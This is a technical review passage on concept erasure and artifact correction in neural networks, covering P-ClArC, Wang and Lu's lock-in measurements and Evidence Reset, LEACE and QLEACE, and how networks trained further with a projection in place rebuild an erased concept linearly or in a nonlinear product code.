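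The reactive version works better than ordinary P-ClArC on clean images, but it does not remove the artifact more thoroughly. The relevance of natural artifacts in VGG16 was 17.2% with both conditions, compared with 15.1% for ordinary P-ClArC. When every image contained a pasted reflection, VGG16's accuracy was 27.4% with the reactive version and 56.8% with ordinary P-ClArC. Bareeva and colleagues point out that the conditions can fail to trigger the edit when it is needed.

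A conditional edit can also leave a new nonlinear trace, because it gives all images with a detected artifact the same value along $v$ while the others keep their natural spread. Even if the two groups have the same mean, a nonlinear probe could identify the edited images by that value. There is no particular reason to expect the later layers of an already trained network to use this trace, since it did not exist during training.

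### How a background spreads across the grid

P-ClArC edits one direction, whereas Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, replaced all the activations at an artifact's location, one layer at a time. This tests how deep into the network the artifact's influence on the prediction can still be removed at that location.

Their main datasets consist of composite images, so they could change an artifact and leave the rest of the image intact. Waterbirds shows landbirds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds, and in training the background matches the bird 95% of the time. UrbanCars shows urban and country cars. The background and an accompanying object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

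For every image $x$, they made a matched image $x^-$ without the artifact. In Waterbirds, for example, they pasted the same bird onto the opposite kind of background. They kept only the pairs in which this lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5. Then they carried out the following steps at each layer:

1. Run the network on both images and store the activations.
2. In the run on $x$, replace the activations at the artifact's location with those from $x^-$. Leave every other location unchanged.
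3. Run the remaining layers and record the logit.

Let $y(x)$ be the original logit, $y(x^-)$ the logit for the matched image, and $y_l$ the logit after a replacement at layer $l$. *Withdrawability* is the share of the artifact's effect that the replacement removes:

$$W_l = \frac{y(x) - y_l}{y(x) - y(x^-)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the replacement works as well as removing the artifact from the image, and 0 means that it has no effect. *Locality* measures where the activations of the two runs differ. Let $\delta_l(u)$ be their difference at location $u$, and $M$ the set of locations that the artifact covers. Then

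$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u \in M} \lVert \delta_l(u) \rVert}{\sum_{u} \lVert \delta_l(u) \rVert}.$$

A hypothetical network with two locations shows how the two measures can give different results. Location A covers the background and holds 1 if there is water. Location B covers the bird and starts at 0. Each of four blocks adds half of A's value to B, and the classifier uses only B.

| Replacement after block | A | B | Locality | B at the end, with A set to 0 | Withdrawability |
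|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.00 |

After the fourth block, a probe can still detect the water perfectly from A, but changing A no longer affects the prediction. Setting A to zero before then prevents further copying but does not undo earlier copying.

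### The depth at which a local replacement stops working

Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 at 17 points and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, at 13. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. They define an artifact's *lock-in* as withdrawability of 0.2 or less at three consecutive points. In the table, a depth of 0 is the first point tested and 1 is the last.

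| Dataset | Network | Pairs that reach lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Locality falls before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 82.9% |

In the vision transformer on Waterbirds, the local replacement typically stopped working around block 7 of 12. On two other datasets, one of dogs in different environments and one of ordinary objects, the median depths were between 0.60 and 0.67.

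The method implies that this is bypass rather than re-derivation. If $M$ covered every location, the remaining layers would receive exactly the activations of the matched image, and withdrawability would be 1 at every depth. Any shortfall must therefore come from locations that the replacement did not cover, where information about the artifact had already arrived. Similarly, in BERT, an edit at the noun could no longer remove the noun's number once that information had reached the verb.

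Wang and Lu checked whether they had drawn the replaced region too narrowly. Widening it delayed lock-in, but lock-in remained common. Even their widest region in ResNet-50 left at least 10% of the locations unchanged, so this result does not conflict with the argument above. As another control, they replaced the background with a different one of the same kind, such as water with other water, which did not reproduce the pattern. The depth of lock-in was also fairly stable for a given image. When they chose the replacement background in two different ways, the depths had a rank correlation of 0.79 across 2,312 pairs.

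Some loss of withdrawability follows from the design of the networks. A standard vision transformer classifies the image from a *class token* that doesn't belong to any patch, and the replacement never includes this token. If ViT-B/16 works this way here, a replacement after the last block can't affect the prediction, so withdrawability must be zero there, and the informative result is how early it falls.

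The result is more surprising for ResNet-50. The network averages its final 7 by 7 grid and then applies one linear layer, so withdrawability at the last block equals the share of the logit change that comes from the replaced cells. In Waterbirds, the replaced cells are those with at least a quarter of their area in the background. If withdrawability there is below 0.2, more than 80% of the background's effect comes from cells that show mostly bird. Only 12 of the 49 cells are mostly bird, so each would have to contribute about 12 times as much as a background cell on average. That is possible, but a network that relies on water would probably get much of its evidence from the cells that show water. An independent replication would be valuable.

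### Correcting the activations before lock-in

Wang and Lu turned the measurement into a correction method, *Evidence Reset*, which leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. It needs a mask of the artifact's location but no matched image at test time. For each image, a small network selects one layer to edit, or none. A second network fills in the activations at the artifact's location from those around it. In training, the selected layer is the one before lock-in with the highest $(1 - L_l)W_l$. At that layer, the artifact has begun to spread, but a local edit can still change the prediction.

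The accuracy figures are for the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, because a network that relies on backgrounds fails there. Each figure is an average over both networks.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Reset at the best single layer for all images | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Depth matters more at the extremes than the small gap between the last two rows suggests. In ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, resets at a fixed depth of 0.5 gave 90.3%, against 87.6% at 0.1 and 81.9% at 0.92. The late resets failed because the background had already spread. Wang and Lu attribute the weaker early results to the second network having too little context at that stage to fill in the missing activations. With true activations from a matched image, early replacement would work best.

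A comparison of each image's best reset before lock-in with its best reset after lock-in also supports the link with lock-in. The best resets before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher. The comparison used the correct labels to choose the layers, so it shows what is possible rather than what an engineer could achieve in practice.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Wang and Lu also report how far each corrected prediction remains from the prediction for the matched image, as a fraction of the original distance. An uncorrected network should therefore score 1, but the main results give 0.89 for Waterbirds and 0.92 for UrbanCars. Removing the artifact from the image itself should score about 0 if it produces the same matched image, but the reported scores are 0.36 and 0.41. In a test of inaccurate masks, Evidence Reset with a perfect mask has a worst-group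 accuracy of 85.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.8% elsewhere in the paper. The general pattern across depths doesn't depend on these figures, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Erasing a direction or replacing a location

Wang and Lu's Evidence Reset is meant to restore the prediction that the network would have made without the artifact, whereas erasers such as LEACE and INLP are meant to make a concept unreadable. They argue that an artifact can affect the decision even when a linear probe cannot detect it in the activations, because its influence may be nonlinear, lie in other units or already be part of later computations.

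The methods also miss different information about the artifact. LEACE or P-ClArC, applied to the whole grid, removes one direction at every location, but information about the artifact can survive in other directions, from which later layers may re-derive it. Replacing the activations at the artifact's location removes every direction there, including any nonlinear trace, but leaves copies elsewhere intact. Lock-in is therefore no evidence that LEACE would fail at a deep layer, since LEACE would also edit the locations to which the artifact had spread.

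Neither P-ClArC study compares an edit at one layer with edits at every layer, and Wang and Lu make each replacement in a separate run. The closest test, on UrbanCars, corrects two artifacts in the same run. Resetting the background and then the accompanying object, each at its own layer, gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 78.3% for resetting both at one layer. Each artifact was still edited only once, so the gain shows that different artifacts should be corrected at different depths, but it doesn't show that repeated erasure helps.

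Repeating a local replacement at every later layer would probably add little once the artifact has spread, because the classifier could use the copies at other locations directly.

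## Networks trained further with the projection in place

All the networks discussed so far had fixed weights. If an engineer keeps training a network while an eraser is active, for example to adapt the network to new data, the blocks around the eraser can adjust to the erasure. *LEACE* suggests building concept scrubbing into training, but leaves open whether the network would then learn to encode the concept purely nonlinearly.

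Earlier work had shown that further training can quickly repair a network. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise names in text. They ranked its neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. The network's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it was back at 0.915, and neurons in earlier layers had come to represent much of the concept. However, further training could change the zeroed weights, whereas a projection can stay in place throughout.

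In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained further with the projection in place can rebuild the erased concept linearly if the projection stays fixed. If someone keeps refitting the projection, the network can switch to a nonlinear code.

### Why training rewrites the concept

Two coordinates are enough to show how a network can rebuild an erased concept linearly. Suppose the stream holds $(z, c)$, where $z$ is the unwanted concept and $c$ is a feature the task legitimately needs. The two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has to predict $z + c$, and its output layer adds the two coordinates. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves the output layer with $(0, c)$, so it predicts $c$.

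Let $k$, initially 0, be the weight with which the embedding writes $z$ into the second coordinate. The prediction is $c + kz$ and the mean squared error is $(1-k)^2$, so gradient descent increases $k$ until it reaches 1. The output layer then receives $(0, c + z)$ and predicts perfectly again. The weight that writes $z$ into the first coordinate never changes, because the projection deletes that coordinate before it can affect the error.

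The rebuilt concept $z$ now shares the second coordinate with $c$. If the engineer fits a new projection, it removes that coordinate, and both $z$ and $c$ are lost. A larger network has more spare directions, but a new projection can still remove some of the information needed for the task.

Fel and colleagues show that skip connections spread this pressure over the whole lower part of a residual network. Let $W_i$ be the matrix with which block $i$ writes to the stream, and $g_i$ the activations that it multiplies. For every block below the projection, each training step includes a change of the form

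$$\Delta W_i \propto -(Pw)\,E[\delta\, g_i]^{\top}.$$

Here $P$ is the projection, $w$ is the direction in which the layers above read the stream (treating them as linear), and $\delta$ is the prediction minus the target. Once the projection has removed $z$, the error contains a multiple of $-z$. So $E[\delta g_i]$ is nonzero for any activation $g_i$ that covaries with $z$, and the block starts to write $z$ along $Pw$, the part of $w$ that the projection leaves intact. Neither $E[\delta g_i]$ nor $Pw$ depends on how much of the concept is already there, so the block starts rebuilding it at the first training step.

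The formula has the same form for every block because the skip connections also carry the error signal back to earlier layers unchanged during training. Other terms pass through the intervening blocks and depend on their weights. The derivation requires blocks that add their output directly to the stream, as in LLaMA, so it does not cover networks that normalise after the addition, such as BERT.

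The projection deletes whatever the block just before it writes along the erased directions, so that block's output matrix gets no gradient along them. Earlier blocks can still learn to use these directions, because a later block can read the concept from them before the projection and copy it into directions that the projection leaves intact. Blocks after the projection can also write into the erased directions again, so keeping those directions empty would require a projection at every later layer.

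How long training continues also matters. In a linear model with squared loss, Fel and colleagues found that recovery has a fast and a slow phase if the concept correlates with legitimate features. In the fast phase, the model restores about half of its original reliance on the concept and relies more on the correlated features. In the slow phase, it shifts the remaining weight back to the concept. If the legitimate features explain 90% of the concept's variance, stopping between the phases leaves 53% of the original reliance and only about 2% of the extra loss that the projection caused. If the concept is independent of the legitimate features, the model can undo the extra loss only by using the concept again.

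### A fixed projection and a refitted one

Fel and colleagues tested the theory in a small network with nonlinear blocks. They trained it on seven independent inputs, six legitimate and one unwanted, all of which influenced a yes-or-no label. The residual stream had 32 dimensions, with one ReLU block below the edit, one above it, and a linear output layer. The best possible accuracy was 0.792, or 0.608 without the unwanted input.

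After 10,000 training steps, they projected out the direction in which the stream covaried with the unwanted input. They then trained all the weights for another 6,000 steps, either keeping the projection fixed or refitting it every 20 steps. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

With a fixed projection, a linear probe recovered the concept from the projected stream with an $R^2$ of 1.00 by step 100, and the network was back at its best possible accuracy. A fresh projection could still remove the rebuilt concept, but it did more damage than the first because the concept now shared directions with the legitimate inputs. During the first 1,000 steps, accuracy just after a fresh projection was between 0.42 and 0.56, sometimes below chance.

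When the projection was refitted every 20 steps, the network at first rebuilt the concept linearly between refits. Up to step 500, a linear probe applied just before each refit had an average $R^2$ of 0.89 to 0.98, and each new projection removed what the network had rebuilt. The network then changed its encoding, and the linear probe's $R^2$ fell to between 0.12 and 0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.95 to 0.96. By step 600 to 800, accuracy just after a fresh projection was within 0.01 of the optimum in every run.

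The last measurement is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of probe. No network can score above 0.608 without information about the unwanted input, so one that scores 0.79 immediately after a linear erasure must be using nonlinearly encoded information about that input.

The table compares these networks with a third one, in which Fel and colleagues removed the block above the edit so that the linear output layer read the projected stream directly. The last column gives the size of the nonlinear code relative to the whole projected stream. In the networks with a block above the edit, this was 8 to 10% when the edit began.

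| Network | Accuracy just after a fresh projection, late in training | Size of the nonlinear code at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed projection | 0.57–0.60 | 5–6% |
| Refitted every 20 steps | 0.788–0.790 | 27–29% |
| Refitted every 20 steps, no block above | 0.50–0.51 | 11–13% |

Without a nonlinear block above the edit, the network could not use the code. It kept rebuilding the concept along the directions that carried the legitimate inputs, so each refit removed some of the concept and some of those inputs. After about 600 steps, its output was nearly the same for every input.

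This control suggests how concept scrubbing might behave during training. If an eraser also acts just before a linear output layer, the kind of evasion seen in the second network should fail, because the output layer can't decode a nonlinear trace. But the network might also lose legitimate information. No network in the paper was trained with erasers at every layer.

The refitting interval at which the network switches to a nonlinear code is uncertain. The five-seed experiment found a switch at 20 steps. In a separate run with a single seed, the network switched when refits came every 10 steps or fewer, but at intervals of 20 steps or more it kept rebuilding the concept linearly, with a probe $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.93. A plausible explanation for the switch is that frequent refits keep undoing the linear rebuild but leave the nonlinear code to grow. The linear rebuild is fast because the layers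 above already read the directions it uses. A nonlinear code is useful only once the block above has learned to decode it, and that block gains little from learning to decode a weak code, so both develop slowly.

### The concept as a product

The code that the network learned is approximately the concept multiplied by a combination of the legitimate inputs. A single ReLU unit already computes something similar. Let $z$ and $c$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. For all four combinations,

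$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c + z) = \tfrac12\,(1 + c + z + zc).$$

Suppose the stream holds $z$, $c$ and this unit's output. The covariances of these three coordinates with $z$ are $(1, 0, \tfrac12)$. Projecting out that direction leaves $c$ in the second coordinate and a multiple of $q = 1 + c + zc$ in each of the other two. The projection therefore removes the term in $z$ alone but keeps the product $zc$.

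| $z$ | $c$ | ReLU($c + z$) | $q$ | $\lvert q - 1\rvert - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The average of $q$ is 1 for both values of $z$, so a linear probe fails. But the last column equals $z$ in every row, and two ReLU units can compute it, as in the hand-built network with the ruler. That network was built with the product already in the stream, whereas here an ordinary ReLU unit produces it as a by-product of adding two numbers.

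For inputs of any size, the surviving term has the same sign as the product and the magnitude of the smaller input. Fel and colleagues show that averaging over many such units gives a smoother version. In their network, the formula "concept times a weighted sum of the legitimate inputs, divided by the length of the input vector" explained 92 to 94% of the code's variance.

The code existed before any training under the projection. In a network with random weights, a nonlinear probe read the concept with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.95 after a linear erasure. In the trained network, it reached 0.90 to 0.93 just after the first projection. But for the first few hundred steps with refitting, accuracy after a fresh projection stayed close to 0.608, so the block above made little use of the information the probe could read. With more training, the code became stronger and the block learned to decode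 it.

A nonlinear probe that succeeds just after linear erasure shows that later layers could re-derive the concept, but their existing weights may not be suited to doing so. BERT and AION-1 made their concepts linearly readable again without further training, but the small network's output showed no comparable recovery until the network was trained further.

### The probe's direction and the covariance direction

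These results depend on which direction the projection removes. Fel and colleagues also tried projecting out the weight direction of a least-squares probe for the unwanted input. A new linear probe still predicted that input with an $R^2$ of 1.00, and task accuracy stayed at 0.79. The projection had in effect left the information in place, so the network did not need to rebuild it.

The covariance direction $\mathrm{Cov}(r, z)$ shows how the stream $r$ moves when the concept $z$ changes. The probe's weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(r, z)$, where $\Sigma$ is the stream's covariance matrix. They differ from the covariance direction because they also have to cancel variation from the other inputs. In this network, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.27 to 0.52.

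Projecting out a direction $u$ of length 1 leaves the covariance

$$(I - uu^{\top})\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, z),$$

which is zero only if $u$ is parallel to $\mathrm{Cov}(r, z)$. This is also why P-ClArC can leave an artifact linearly readable. An experimenter who made this mistake and then found the concept in a later layer could wrongly conclude that the network had recovered it.

The choice of direction also matters for training methods that leave the activations unedited. In a test on Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues penalised a classifier for being sensitive to one direction. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when that direction was the difference between the background means, which is parallel to the covariance direction. It was about 80% with the weights of a logistic probe and 61 to 63% with the least-squares probe's direction.

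### Waterbirds with a trainable network

Fel and colleagues made Waterbirds harder for their experiments with real images. All 2,066 training birds had the background that matched their class, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer already trained on unlabelled images, and estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both kinds of background. Further training without correction gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%.

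Erasure worked well when DINOv2's weights stayed fixed. With projection or LEACE applied to DINOv2's final vectors, a newly trained classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. A frozen encoder can't adapt to the eraser, and the classifier can use only the information that remains.

The researchers also trained the whole network with an eraser after block 9. Projection and LEACE now gave lower worst-group accuracy than the sensitivity penalties, which reached 85.9 to 93.8%. Just after LEACE, a probe along the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44, no better than guessing. A refitted linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. The covariances for land and water still differed in direction.

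Within two layers, the background could again be decoded with both linear probes. Nobody had refitted the original probe to the edited network, so its recovery suggests that the background returned in roughly its old form. The experiment on galaxy size did not settle whether erased information returns in this way.

The paper attributes the return of the erased information to the nonlinear code, which the next layer can turn back into a linear one. The probe results support this, but they don't show how much of the code came from training, since a ReLU layer can contain such a code from the start. They also don't show that the network learned the same product as the small network. Bypass could also contribute if the eraser edited only the class token, because later attention could then copy the background from the image patches.

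At the last layer, by contrast, neither linear nor nonlinear probes could reliably read the background from the output of the eraser, which the researchers refitted at every training step. On the eraser's input, both probes scored above 0.96, and the difference between the background means kept 90% of its original length. So DINOv2 continued to represent the background in a form that LEACE could remove.

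Fel and colleagues explain that there is no nonlinear code here because the classifier is linear and could not have used one. That would match the result from the small network with no block above the edit. However, their general setup for a trainable DINOv2 includes a nonlinear classifier with three layers, which could in principle have learned to decode such a code. The last-layer result therefore supports the explanation less strongly than the control in the small network does.

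The networks' representations of the background and the bird also became more entangled. The cosine similarity between their mean-difference directions rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2, and from 0.14 to 0.44 in a ResNet-50 trained the same way. As in the two-coordinate example, an eraser refitted to the background then removes more of the information the classifier needs.

### Erasing more than the means

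The product code shows up in the covariances, so an eraser that equalised both the means and the covariances would remove it. Quirke and Belrose (2025) derived such an eraser, called QLEACE, in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. They applied erasers to training images instead of activations, with the image's class as the concept to erase, and then trained networks on the edited images. Every layer therefore came after the edit and could learn to use whatever class information remained.

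LEACE slowed learning and raised the final loss in every network tested, and making the networks wider hardly helped. QLEACE usually slowed simple feedforward networks even more. But in two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data and then dropped below that of networks trained on the original images.

The eraser partly caused this. QLEACE transforms each class differently, which can leave a new trace of the label in higher-order statistics, and these networks learned to use it. A variant that transforms all images in the same way can't add such a trace, but it leaves some of the covariance differences in place. Quirke and Belrose conclude that the known quadratic erasers are unreliable.

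A more general nonlinear eraser might leave less information to recover. Simai and colleagues tested their eraser on biographies with a four-layer network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. All three predicted gender with accuracy within 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points of the 53.7% achieved by always guessing the majority class, and predicted profession with 73 to 75% accuracy. But on tweets, the nearest-neighbour classifier still predicted the erased concept with 57.3% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the majority guess.

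These probes read fixed representations, so they do not test what a network would learn with the eraser in place. Fel and colleagues point out that their analysis does not rule out a network moving a concept into products of more than two features, or spreading it over several layers or token positions. The concept could therefore return even if an eraser removed the two-feature product, although results from the small network suggest that more complex codes would take longer to learn.
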